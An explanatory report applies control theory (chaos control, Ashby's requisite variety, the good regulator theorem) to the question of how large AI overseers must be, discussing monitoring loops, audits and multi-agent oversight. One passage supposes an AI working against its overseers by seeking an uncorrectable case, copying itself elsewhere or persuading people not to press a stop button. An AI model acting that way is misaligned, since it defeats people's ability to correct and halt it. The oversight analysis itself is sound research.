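# How small controllers steer chaotic and high-dimensional systems, and what that implies for AI oversight

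## Background: chaos, feedback and the question about overseers

Control theory is the study of how to make a system behave as intended by acting on it. Engineers developed it for aircraft, power grids and chemical plants, but its terms apply to anything that changes over time, including an insect population or an AI model producing text. The system someone wants to steer is called the controlled system, and whatever measures it and acts on it is called the controller. A thermostat, a pilot, and a safety team that tests an AI model and retrains it are all controllers. An overseer is a controller that judges an AI system's behaviour and can correct it, and it may be a person, group or program.

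How large must a controller be, compared with the system it controls? Physicists have known since 1990 that tiny adjustments to a single parameter can hold a chaotic system on a steady course, even though nobody can predict such a system far ahead. Some writers on AI safety conclude from a different result, published by the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby in the 1950s, that overseers must match the complexity of the AI they oversee. Weighing these two ideas requires some terms, and one very small example is enough to explain most of them.

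### A chaotic system in one line of arithmetic

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines what it will do next, and its dimension is the length of that list. A swinging pendulum has two dimensions, its angle and its speed. A language model's state is far larger. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes generative models in terms of control theory, and one of the states it defines is a table with a row of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. For a 1,000-token text in a model that uses 4,096 numbers per token, that state has about four million dimensions.

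The logistic map has dimension one. A map is a rule that turns the present state into the next one, and this rule is

x' = r x (1 − x)

where x lies between 0 and 1 and r is a parameter, a number set from outside. Biologists have used it as a crude model of a population, with x as the fraction of the largest possible size. At r = 3.7825, one of the values that Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, chose for their simulations, x never settles down. Two starting values that differ by 0.001 soon have nothing to do with each other:

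| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.275 | 0.231 | 0.044 |
| 12 | 0.621 | 0.943 | 0.322 |

Every step applies the same multiplication, with no randomness. Both sequences stay between about 0.194 and 0.946 and wander in that range without repeating. A chaotic attractor is a bounded set of states that a system wanders over in this way.

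At each step the map multiplies a small gap by its slope at the current point, r(1 − 2x). Gaps shrink near x = 0.5, where the slope is almost zero, and roughly triple near 0.9. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the natural logarithm of the slope's size. Touchette and Lloyd give 0.4088 for this value of r, so gaps grow by a factor of about 1.5 in an average step. A negative exponent would mean that nearby states draw together. Twelve average steps would widen a gap 135-fold. The gap in the table grew 322-fold, since growth over any particular twelve steps can be well above or below the average. At the average rate, measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends a forecast by fewer than six steps.

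The system also has a fixed point, a state that stays the same from one step to the next. Setting x' equal to x gives x = 1 − 1/r, which is 0.7356. The slope there is 2 − r, or −1.7825, so the fixed point repels nearby states: every small deviation changes sign and grows by 78% per step. A system that starts 0.001 above the fixed point is 0.010 away after four steps and 0.093 away after eight. The first sequence in the table passes close to the fixed point at step 9, when it reaches 0.754, and then swings away through 0.701, 0.793 and 0.621.

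A fixed point is the simplest periodic orbit. Other orbits repeat every two steps, every four, and so on. According to *Controlling Chaos*, a chapter of lecture notes from the California Institute of Technology (2000), chaotic attractors contain many such orbits, all unstable, and a wandering trajectory eventually comes arbitrarily close to any of them. To hold the system on one of these orbits, a person can therefore wait until the trajectory comes near it.

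In a system with more than one dimension, a fixed point can repel along some directions and attract along others. A ball at the top of a mountain pass rolls back if pushed towards either peak and rolls away if pushed towards either valley. Suppose that deviations grow by a factor of 1.8 per step along an unstable direction and halve along a stable one. After five steps, a state that started 0.01 away from the fixed point in both directions is 0.19 away along the unstable direction and 0.0003 away along the stable one. In the long run only the unstable deviation needs correcting. Adding a thousand more stable directions would not change that, so the number of dimensions alone is a poor guide to how hard a system is to hold near a fixed point.

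### Acting blindly and acting on measurements

Open-loop control means acting without measuring the system's state. Touchette and Lloyd compare it to a throttle or a hand brake. Closed-loop control, or feedback, means measuring the state, choosing a response, applying it, and repeating this at each step. In their formal definition, the controller's setting is statistically independent of the system's state under open-loop control and correlated with it under closed-loop control.

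Their smallest example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller that can only leave the bit alone or flip it. If the controller acts without reading the bit, the odds stay fifty-fifty whichever action it picks. If it reads the bit first, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the bit always ends at 0. Reading matters here only because the actions are so limited. A controller that could set the bit to 0 from either state would not need to read it first.

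A controller cannot reset the logistic map if it may only nudge r among values at which the map is chaotic, because each of those settings stretches the gaps between nearby states on average. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* shows that the best a blind controller can then do is pick the setting that spreads the possible states most slowly. A feedback controller avoids this problem by measuring x at every step, so it needs only the current value and a rough forecast of the next one.

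This is why *Controlling Chaos* (Ott and Spano, 1995), a magazine article that shares its title with the Caltech chapter, describes chaotic systems as impossible to predict over long periods but controllable with tiny perturbations. The weather is a less clear-cut example. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts the limit of weather prediction at about ten days, but notes that people can still influence the weather to some extent, such as by seeding clouds, if they readjust their actions every day.

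### Four meanings of "small"

Calling a controller small can mean four different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A controller's size can refer to its number of inputs, meaning the separate quantities it adjusts. For the logistic map, that number is one. A system with more unstable directions does not automatically need more inputs. The Caltech chapter *Controlling Chaos* points out that near a fixed point, a single parameter is typically enough to control several unstable directions, provided that it has some effect along each of them.

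A controller's strength, meaning how far it pushes each input, is a separate matter. In one of Touchette and Lloyd's simulations of the logistic map, the controller acted only when x lay between 0.725 and 0.745, and it shifted r by seven times the distance between x and the fixed point. The shift could never exceed about 0.074, or 2% of r. A push on a single input can also be extremely strong, as when an operator cuts the power.

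The data rate is the number of bits per step that must pass from the controlled system to the controller's action. A sensor that reports which of four equally likely intervals contains x supplies two bits, and one that distinguishes 1,024 such intervals supplies ten. A controller that applies only one small input to the system might still need a precise sensor and a fast connection to it.

The fourth meaning is how much of the controlled system the controller must model. Holding the logistic map at its fixed point takes three numbers: where the point is, how quickly deviations grow there, and how far a change in r moves the next state. The controller can estimate these without knowing the equation, by watching the system pass near the point a few times. Judging an AI model's work looks more demanding, since for free-form text nobody can reduce what the judge must distinguish to three numbers.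 *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) examines language models that grade the outputs of other models. It applies to them a theorem from cybernetics that the best possible regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, and it argues that a judge must be able to tell apart any two situations that deserve different verdicts.

### What overseers do, and what the dispute is about

The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

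Developers can also change the model itself, most often by training it on human judgements of its answers. Amo Alonso and Pavone count this as feedback too. They distinguish it from corrections made while the model is running because it acts on the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which change more slowly than anything else in the system.

Oversight in practice is therefore a loop. Judging outputs is the measurement, and overriding, retraining and stopping are the inputs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for people and institutions as sensing, decision-making and intervention, and traces losses of control to failures in each of the three. The inputs differ greatly in how much information they need. A stop button, like the reset action for the single bit, takes every running state to the same halted one, so it works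 without any knowledge of the state, although deciding when to press it does require such knowledge. Retraining a model to stop giving one kind of bad answer while still giving good ones takes far more information.

The dispute is about how big this loop has to be. One side says that an overseer must match the complexity of the AI it oversees. The claim rests on Ashby's law of requisite variety, which requires a regulator to have enough distinct responses for the disturbances it faces. Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, states the strong version, that the controller of a complex system must be at least as complex as the system. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the law among the results that limit human control of AI. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses it to argue against relying on a single audit, which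 acts once on AI agents that keep producing new behaviour. The other side can point to chaotic systems that a tiny, one-dimensional input stabilizes, and to much ordinary engineering. Amo Alonso and Pavone observe that engineers made jet engines and chemical reactors safe without a complete analysis of either, by sensing a few relevant quantities and correcting them. But they expect a generative model to need a hierarchy of controllers, each working at its own timescale, rather than a single small one.

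The two sides may not contradict each other. An overseer could be able to adjust far fewer things than an AI model can and still have to match the model in some other respect, so the report first explains what must be matched under Ashby's law. It then turns to systems in which small controllers are known to work. It covers how small corrections hold a single chaotic system, how many bits per step those corrections require, how many control points larger systems need, and which nodes to choose in a network.

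The checks on AI come after the simpler cases because they depend on three conditions that those cases bring out: whether a few inputs can steer a model at all, whether an overseer can see and verify what it would have to measure, and whether the system changes in response to its controller. The third doesn't arise with the logistic map, whose equation keeps the same form however long someone adjusts r. But training on an overseer's verdicts changes the model that the overseer is trying to judge.

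## State what has to be matched: Ashby's law and its use in arguments about AI

Ashby's law represents control as a table. Each row is a disturbance, an event that could push the outcome away from where someone wants it, and each column is a response the controller can make. The controller sees which disturbance has occurred and picks a response, and the cell where that row and column meet gives the outcome.

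Suppose that a dial should stay still, and that twelve possible disturbances push it forward by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 notches. The controller can leave the dial alone, pull it back one notch or pull it back two. These are the first six rows of the table, with the controller's choices in bold:

| Push (notches) | Leave alone | Pull back 1 | Pull back 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −1 |
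| 2 | 2 | **1** | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| 4 | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | **4** | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | **4** |

If the controller continues this way, the dial always ends at 1, 4, 7 or 10. No other set of choices can reduce the number of final positions below four. Each position appears only once in any column, so a given response can bring only one disturbance to a given position. Three responses can therefore bring at most three disturbances to the same position, and twelve disturbances need at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 positions.

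In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby usually measured variety as a logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

For the dial, the difference in bits is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, which corresponds to four outcomes. Holding the dial at a single position would take twelve responses. Because the proof only counts cells in a table, no new device or material can get around the limit. Experiments matter because they reveal the table for a particular system.

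A controller can meet the minimum set by the law and still fail. Suppose its twelve responses pull the dial back by 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 1,100 notches. It has enough variety, but each disturbance still leaves the dial in a different position. The law also covers only the number of different outcomes, not whether they are good. Twelve responses that push the dial further forward, by 0 to 11 notches, can hold it steady at 12, which is as far from zero as the worst disturbance would have put it.

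This calculation does not use the number of variables in the controlled system. Ashby warned against blaming size for the difficulty of regulating large systems, because the usual cause is the variety of the disturbances. Size does have an indirect effect, because a system with more parts tends to offer more places for disturbances to enter, and any uncertainty about a part's initial state also counts as a disturbance.

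A second form of the law allows for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to specify which possibility occurred:

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − I

Here I is the number of bits of information that the response carries about the disturbance. For any given response, different disturbances produce different outcomes, so the disturbance can be worked out from the response and the outcome together. Any uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once the response is known must therefore show up in the outcome. A controller that varies its responses at random gains nothing from having many of them, because random responses carry no information about the disturbance. For chaotic systems, the same reasoning leads to a minimum data rate for feedback.

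Entropy is an average, so it can hide rare events. If one of the twelve pushes occurs 89% of the time and the other eleven occur 1% each, the entropy of the disturbances falls from 3.58 bits to 0.88. A controller that always gives the response suited to the common push will look nearly adequate by this measure, even though it mishandles 11% of cases. Counting the rows is safer where a single failure could be a disaster.

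### When one response covers many disturbances

The counting argument depends on a condition: no response may turn two different disturbances into the same outcome. The dial satisfies it, because pulling back two notches always leaves a push of 5 and a push of 6 in different places. Many real systems don't, and Ashby extended the law to cover them. If a single response can turn up to k different disturbances into the same outcome, the bound becomes:

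V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(responses)

Suppose someone fits the dial with a stiff mechanism that lets it rest in only a few positions. A push of 1 to 4 notches leaves it at position 1, a push of 5 to 8 leaves it at position 2, and a push of 9 to 12 leaves it at position 3. The controller can return it to zero by pulling it back one, two or three positions. Here k is 4, and 12 ÷ (4 × 3) = 1. Three responses are enough to correct all twelve pushes, and the controller only needs to know the dial's position, not which push occurred.

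Cyberneticians call this kind of absorption buffering. Ashby's example was a tortoise's shell, which reduces the effect of many kinds of bites and blows to almost nothing without any information about what is coming. He contrasted it with a fencer without armour, who has to watch the opponent closely and vary his defence as much as the opponent varies the attack. A controller needs less information and fewer responses when the system it faces is buffered, because the buffering absorbs many of the disturbances.

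Tolerance lowers the requirement as well. If m different outcomes are all acceptable, then

responses needed ≥ disturbances ÷ (k × m)

The original dial, with no buffering, needs only three responses if positions 1, 4, 7 and 10 are all acceptable. Anyone who argues that a controller has too few responses therefore has to estimate k and m as well as the number of disturbances.

A long history of disturbances can also be easier to handle than it looks. Ashby imagined a heated water bath that is exposed to one of three disturbances at a time: a cold draught, sunshine, or a cold object that someone puts in the water. A series of 400 such disturbances can occur in 3^400 ways, a number with 191 digits, and the bath must be able to produce as many sequences of responses. But a device with three rules, one per disturbance, can produce all of them. The difficulty depends on whether the history repeats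 items from a short list or keeps adding new ones.

### What "model" means in the good regulator theorem

A later theorem seems to require a controller to have a model of the system as well as enough responses. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that modelling is a necessary part of regulation. Engineers had treated it as one option among several.

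In their set-up, events occur in the controlled system with fixed probabilities, and the controller responds to each one. Each pair of event and response leads to an outcome. The controller may respond to the same event differently at different times, and the best controller minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

The proof first shows that all the responses the best controller uses for a given event must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the controller would not have been the best. The controller can therefore keep just one response for each event without changing the outcomes. The simplest of the best controllers follows a fixed rule that assigns one response to each event, and this rule is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

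Such a rule can discard nearly all information about the system. The rule for the stiff dial assigns twelve pushes to three responses, and a simple thermostat assigns every temperature to "on" or "off". The proof even allows a rule that gives the same response to every event, which would be the best rule for a system that settles down by itself. A controller like that doesn't model anything in the ordinary sense of the word. The paper's abstract describes the result as an isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence between controller and system, but the theorem establishes only a mapping that may assign many events to the same response.

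Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a controller can be just as successful without being a model, although they called such controllers unnecessarily complex. They also said that "isomorphism" has so many definitions that a writer could make almost any claim true by choosing among them.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has criticized the theorem along similar lines. He also objects that its controller responds directly to the system's state, so it never has to infer anything hidden from partial evidence, which is the main use people have for models. In his repaired version, the controller must store what it has observed before it learns which of many goals it must serve. If the possible goals are varied enough, its memory has to keep all the information the observations contain about the system's state.

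Under Wentworth's conditions, an overseer needs a substantial model if it has to answer questions nobody has thought of yet, as people who judge an AI's free-form answers often do, but not if it only has to check whether a temperature has passed a limit. Experiments on AI judges can test whether they make the distinctions that *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* requires of them. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* points out that the theorem applies only to an overseer who can affect what happens next, so it doesn't cover someone who evaluates a system purely in retrospect.

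The 1970 paper also distinguishes between reacting to errors and reacting to their causes, a distinction that may matter more to overseers than the paper's theorem. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the body produce more heat. Nerves in the skin detect cold air and start this response earlier, before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby conclude that a controller that reacts to errors can never remove all variation, because some error has to occur first. Reviewing an AI system's mistakes has the same limitation, which is tolerable when the mistakes are small and reversible.

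### Matching at each scale

Ashby counts a response the same way whether one part of the controller carries it out or all the parts must act together. The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam proposed a multi-scale version of the law, which he and Alexander Siegenfeld later formalized. This version requires the controller to have enough variety at every scale on which different situations call for different responses.

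Ten reviewers who each approve or block one transcript of an AI model's work can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of verdicts. If an incident requires all ten to do the same thing at once, the group has only two options, since either everyone acts or nobody does. The reviewers can't work both ways at once, because coordinating them removes the independence that made 1,024 combinations possible. A group can therefore have too little variety at the scale where a problem occurs, even if it has plenty in total.

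A hypothetical case in *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) shows how this could happen with AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. One agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and writes its conclusion into a memory that other agents share. Those agents start locking accounts, and the human team receives thousands of tickets that each look plausible. Reviewers who work through the tickets one by one have enough variety to handle each ticket but none at the scale of the shared mistake. A single correction to the shared memory would have prevented most of the tickets if made early enough.

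### What arguments about AI take from the law

The law that people quote in arguments about AI often differs from the one Ashby proved. Even Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference site on cybernetics, has two versions that differ on what the controller must match. In a dictionary entry on the site, a regulator must match the variety that disturbs the system through its inputs, which is close to Ashby's own wording. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the same site, has a stronger version, in which a controller can control something only to the extent that it has enough internal variety to represent it. Ashby's table supports only the first version, which requires enough responses to the disturbances but not a representation of the system.

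*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same shift. It states as a theorem that complete control of an environment requires a controller with at least as many distinguishable states as the environment. This is false without Ashby's condition, and the stiff dial and a stop button are both counterexamples. The paper is about agents that act in an environment, not people who oversee them. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent needs both enough possible actions and enough internal states to match its environment. Yet they recommend that agents work with a compressed version of the task and use their full range only when the compressed version fails. That advice makes sense only if many states of the environment can share a response.

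Another argument keeps to Ashby's meaning. It starts with a robot vacuum cleaner whose remote control has three buttons, each of which sends it to a different room. The owner of a four-room flat can tell without testing the remote that single presses can't send the vacuum to every room. Sequences of two presses would give nine signals, but they take longer. The argument then turns to a group of people who supervise a very capable AI. The AI reports truthfully, spots every potential problem and refers each decision it is unsure about to the group, but there is a limit to how fast people can think.

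Four futures are then possible. First, the decisions may outgrow what people can handle, so people lose control even though the AI's goal is to keep them in control. Second, people may find ways to think faster. Third, the number of decisions that need a human answer may stay constant while the AI grows. Fourth, people may convey what they want once, in a finite amount of information, after which the AI needs no further answers.

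This argument works only if the number of decisions per hour that call for different human answers is large. If it is, the conclusion follows from Ashby's law. But the law doesn't determine that number, so it can't be used to tell which of the four futures is likely. It may take a lot of luck for the number of important decisions to stay constant as AI systems grow, but that is a forecast about AI and doesn't follow from Ashby's table.

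Chin and colleagues list requisite variety as one of four things people need to be in control, along with the ability to set goals, a working control loop and sufficiently aligned goals. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, AI behaviours count as disturbances in the table only if they threaten people's goals, such as a reliable food supply, which matters whether or not people can constrain a particular AI system. This removes many behaviours from the table, but Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below superintelligence could still disrupt human goals enough for people to lose control.

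They also separate what a system can do from what it will do. Variety in their sense includes the system's power to intervene, how often it can use that power, and whether its decisions will draw on all of it. Ashby's law supports this distinction. A dial controller that could pull back by 0, 1 or 2 notches but always chooses 0 leaves twelve outcomes, just as if it had one response. A government agency that has the legal power to withdraw an AI model but would never use it has no more effective variety than an agency without that power.

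*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* presents the case against one-off audits as an application of Ashby's law, not a proof, which seems right. An audit that ends in a pass or a fail chooses once between two responses, which is too few if the agents' later behaviour needs different treatment from day to day. But the water bath shows that a single act can be enough if it leaves behind a device that keeps responding. An audit that installed working monitors and automatic limits could provide as many responses as the agents require, as long as the auditors foresaw the kinds of behaviour that occur.

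The same paper gives an example in which recording more behaviour doesn't help. One agent may read confidential information about a business deal, and another may send messages to a trading desk. Each action is allowed, and a violation occurs only if information from the first agent reaches the desk through the second. A log of actions looks the same whether or not this happens, so an overseer who reads it cannot respond differently to the two cases, however long the log is. If the log also recorded which message derived from which document, the overseer could tell the cases apart.

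Telukunta and colleagues make the boldest quantitative claim. They hold that unaided human oversight of agents fails mathematically, because the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially while human variety is fixed. Their remedy is an inequality:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G is the gain from aids such as automated sorting, summaries and AI-assisted supervision. The inequality has to hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. The proposal calls for companies to treat any shortfall as a reason not to deploy. It also warns that automated deployment makes the shortfall worse. Going from 50 agents to 100 raises the number of pairs that might interact from 1,225 to 4,950, and the human team doesn't grow to match.

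This argument holds only if the agents' behaviours require different responses, but the inequality counts all distinguishable behaviours, including those that require the same response. Suppose that a fleet can behave in 10,000 distinguishable ways and its overseers have 20 responses. By the inequality, the overseers would need a gain of 500. But if the behaviours fall into 20 kinds, each with a single remedy, the overseers need only recognize the kind. Some of the controls that the CASE paper recommends, such as limiting which tools an agent can use, reduce the number of possible behaviours, so overseers have fewer to respond to.

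An earlier formula in the paper, meant to express the law in terms of entropy, cannot show that oversight fails, because every oversight system satisfies it. It requires the entropy of the oversight system to be at least the entropy of the agents' behaviour minus the uncertainty that remains about that behaviour once the oversight is known. That difference can never exceed the entropy of the oversight system, even if the oversight is a coin toss unrelated to the agents. The paper's empirical studies usefully classify production failures, software tools and public deployments, but they don't measure either side of the inequality.

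Ashby's work does support the idea of a gain. He pointed out that when one regulator builds another, the first's capacity doesn't limit the second's, so people can build machines that regulate more than they could by hand. They still have to select a machine that works. Overseers who rely on an AI supervisor face this problem, since they have to tell a reliable supervisor from one that only appears reliable. The verdict can be recorded in one bit, but Ashby's law doesn't cover how much work it takes to reach it.

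The strongest claim, made by Yampolskiy among others, is that control is impossible. Remmelt Ellen, another writer on AI risk, argues that a self-sustaining AI would affect its surroundings in more ways than any control system could detect, predict and correct. Ashby's law implies such a conclusion only if the number of AI behaviours that need different corrections stays above what overseers can manage, even with their best tools and after every restriction they can place on the AI. Gershenson's version, in which a controller must be at least as complex as the system, would be enough to support it, but that version is stronger than what Ashby proved. Yampolskiy also draws on other results, so his case could still hold if Ashby's law doesn't support it.

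The table gives pessimists a stronger argument if an opponent chooses the row. Ashby noted that his table is the same as the payoff matrix in game theory, where an opponent does choose it. If disturbances come from the weather, a rare one with no good response does harm only rarely. An AI that worked against its overseers would look for that row, and one such row among a million could be enough for it to succeed. A stop button would prevent this if it led to an acceptable outcome in every row, including those in which the AI has already copied itself elsewhere or persuaded people not to press the button. Counting responses can't show whether such a response exists, because that depends on the AI and the people around it.

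## Holding one chaotic system with small corrections

Near an unstable orbit in a chaotic system, deviations along the orbit's stable directions die away without correction, which provides some of the buffering that Ashby's extended law allows for. In their 1990 letter *Controlling Chaos*, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned this into a practical method, now called OGY control after their initials. The method requires one measurable quantity, one adjustable parameter and a period of observation before control begins, but not the system's equations.

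### From a recording to an orbit

A single measurement rarely determines a system's state, but several successive measurements of the same quantity often do. For example, two photographs of a pendulum taken a moment apart reveal its speed as well as its angle. OGY control reconstructs the state from the latest measurement and a few earlier ones at fixed delays. Near an orbit, it needs only as many values as the system has dimensions, so three for a three-dimensional system. A reconstruction that works everywhere would typically need seven.

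The experimenter then turns the continuous motion into a map by recording the state each time the trajectory crosses a chosen surface. If a periodic outside force drives the system, the experimenter can instead record the state once per cycle. A motion that repeats at every crossing appears as a fixed point, and one that repeats at every second crossing appears as a pair of points.

To find a fixed point, the experimenter searches the recording for states that barely change from one step to the next. The map is nearly linear close to such a point, so fitting a linear rule to the states recorded there gives the point's location, its stable and unstable directions, and a multiplier for each direction, which is the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks per step. The experimenter also shifts the parameter slightly and records how far the fixed point moves. Measuring several of the attractor's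 periodic orbits lets the experimenter choose the one that gives the best performance.

The controller then leaves the parameter alone until the trajectory happens to come near the chosen point. When it does, the controller adjusts the parameter slightly so that the next state lands on the point's stable direction. The system's own motion carries the state the rest of the way to the point.

Delayed measurements complicate control because earlier nudges have already influenced them. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000), a review of the field, deals with this by treating the previous nudge as an extra state variable.

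### The control law

The size of the nudge follows from a short calculation with five symbols:

- d is the deviation, the list of differences between the current state and the fixed point.
- p is the nudge, the change in the parameter from its normal value.
- L is the unstable multiplier, whose size is greater than 1.
- f is a list of weights that picks out the unstable part of a deviation. Multiplying each entry of d by the matching weight and adding up gives d·f, which is zero for any deviation that lies along the stable direction.
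- g is the distance and direction in which the fixed point moves per unit of p.

A nudge of p moves the fixed point by pg. For one step, the system behaves as if the moved point were the real one, and multiplies by L the unstable part of its deviation from there. Measured from the original fixed point, the unstable part after that step is

p(g·f) + L[d·f − p(g·f)]

Setting this to zero puts the next state on the stable direction, and solving for p gives the control law:

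p = [L/(L − 1)] × (d·f)/(g·f)

Someone balancing a broom on one palm does something similar, moving the point of support so that the broom's own motion corrects its tilt. The control law fails if g·f is zero, because changing the parameter then shifts the fixed point only along the stable direction, where no correction is needed. If g·f is close to zero, the corrections have to be large.

### A worked example: the Hénon map

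Ott, Grebogi and Yorke tested their method on the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional example of chaos:

x' = A − x² + By
y' = x

With A = 1.4 and B = 0.3, the Hénon map has a chaotic attractor. Since y is the previous value of x, two successive measurements of x give the whole state.

At the fixed point x and y are equal, so x² + 0.7x − 1.4 = 0, and the solution on the attractor is x = y = 0.884. The multipliers solve L² + 1.768L − 0.3 = 0, which gives −1.924 for the unstable direction and 0.156 for the stable one. The weights f are 1 for x and −0.156 for y. Raising A by a small amount moves both coordinates of the fixed point by 0.405 times that amount, so g·f is 0.342. Putting these values into the control law gives

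p = 1.924(x − 0.884) − 0.300(y − 0.884)

Suppose that the system arrives with x 0.02 above the fixed point and y 0.01 below it. The table follows x from there, with the controller on and off:

| Step | Deviation of x, controlled | Nudge to A | Deviation of x, uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0415 | 0.0200 |
| 1 | 0.0027 | −0.0008 | −0.0388 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | −0.00001 | 0.0730 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −0.1460 |

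The largest nudge is 3% of A, and the controller makes almost no correction after the first step. While it runs, it needs only the three numbers in the formula and a limit on the nudge.

### How long the wait is

A controller with a limit on its nudges can act only when the unstable part of the deviation is small enough. For the Hénon map, that part must be less than 0.52 times the maximum nudge. The states where the controller can act form a narrow strip along the stable direction.

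Control can still fail after the state enters the strip, because the control law treats the map as linear. The map's curvature adds an error to the next state proportional to the square of the current state's distance from the fixed point along the strip. If the strip has width w, control succeeds only within roughly √w of the fixed point in that direction. The target region is therefore about w wide and √w long.

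If the system visited all parts of the plane equally often, the chance of hitting this region at any step would be proportional to w × √w, or w to the power 1.5. But the attractor consists of thin layers with gaps between them. It is smooth along the unstable direction, while along the stable direction its dimension is only a fraction, which the two multipliers determine:

ln 1.924 ÷ ln(1/0.156) = 0.352

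The chance of a hit is then proportional to w × (√w)^0.352, or w to the power 1.18. Since w is proportional to the maximum nudge and the mean wait is one divided by the chance of a hit,

mean wait ∝ (maximum nudge)^−1.18

Making the nudges ten times smaller therefore makes the average wait about 15 times longer, and making them a hundred times smaller makes it about 225 times longer. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke checked the law by simulating 128 random starts for each of many limits on nudge size. The average waits followed the predicted line well, with irregularities that the researchers attributed to the attractor's layers. Individual waits follow an exponential distribution, so about one in twenty lasts more than three times the mean.

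An experimenter can shorten the wait by steering the system towards the target from farther away. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reports the first laboratory demonstration, in which small perturbations rapidly moved a chaotic system from an arbitrary state to a chosen one. According to Boccaletti and colleagues, such steering can cut the wait by orders of magnitude. However, the experimenter also has to know how the system behaves far from the orbit.

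### Noise and wrong estimates

Random disturbances keep pushing the system off the orbit. After a correct nudge, almost all of the next deviation in the unstable direction comes from new disturbances, so the system escapes when a single disturbance is larger than half the width of the strip. It then wanders chaotically until it comes near the orbit again.

The escape rate is very sensitive to the nudge limit. If the noise follows a normal distribution and half the strip's width is four standard deviations, the system escapes about once in 16,000 steps. Halving the maximum nudge cuts that half-width to two standard deviations, and the system then escapes about once in 22 steps. It also more than doubles the wait before the controller regains control. The nudges therefore can't be arbitrarily small in a noisy system. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke ran the Hénon map with noise for 1,500 steps at A =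 1.29, allowing nudges of up to 0.2, or 16% of A. The system stayed near the fixed point apart from occasional bursts, which were rarer when the noise was weaker.

The method is more tolerant of errors in the calculated size of the nudge. If every nudge is too large or too small by a fraction e, each step multiplies the size of the unstable part of the deviation by e times L, so the deviation shrinks as long as e is below 1/L. For the Hénon fixed point, that allows an error of up to 52%. Touchette and Lloyd's controller for the logistic map shifted r by seven times the deviation instead of the 9.2 times given by the control law, and the deviation still falls to 42% of its size at each step. An orbit with a multiplier of 10 would tolerate an error of only 10%.

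An error in the estimated location of the fixed point doesn't fade in this way. In the Hénon example, the system settles at a distance from the true point that is nearly twice the error, and the controller has to keep applying corrections to hold it there.

### Only motions the system already has

The nudges can be tiny because the target is an orbit the system would follow without control if nothing disturbed it. When the system is exactly on that orbit, the nudge is zero.

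Holding the system anywhere else takes a permanent push. Keeping the Hénon map at x = y = 0.5, for example, requires A = 0.5² + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.6, a reduction of 57%. A controller limited to changing A by 3% can hold x steady only between 0.867 and 0.901. If none of the existing orbits is acceptable, these small corrections can't help, and someone has to rebuild the system or push it much harder.

Chaos makes this limit less severe, because a chaotic attractor contains infinitely many periodic orbits. At r = 3.8, for example, the logistic map has a fixed point at 0.737 and an orbit that alternates between 0.374 and 0.889. To switch between them, the controller stops acting, waits until the system comes near the new target and then uses the correction settings for that target. The required correction can vary along a single orbit. At 0.889 the shift in r has to be 30 times the deviation, but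 at 0.374 only about four times, in the opposite direction. If a system is already on a stable orbit, small nudges only shift that orbit slightly, so the controller can't choose among orbits this way.

Boccaletti and colleagues describe a simulation in which one parameter controls more than one unstable direction. The simulated system is two connected rods that receive regular kicks. It has four dimensions, two positive Lyapunov exponents and 32 unstable fixed points on its attractor. By varying only the strength of the kicks, by up to 11%, the controller held the system at several of these points in turn. A single nudge generally can't cancel every unstable deviation at once in such cases, so the designer chooses a weight for each variable that makes every multiplier smaller than 1 in size under feedback, which means small deviations die out over repeated kicks.

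### Feedback from one period earlier

OGY control requires someone to locate the orbit and measure its directions. In 1992 the physicist Kęstutis Pyragas proposed a method that needs neither. The controller compares the current measurement with the one taken exactly one period earlier and applies a push proportional to the difference:

push = K × (earlier value − current value)

If the system is on an orbit with that period, the two values are equal and the push is zero. The designer only needs to know the period and find a suitable K.

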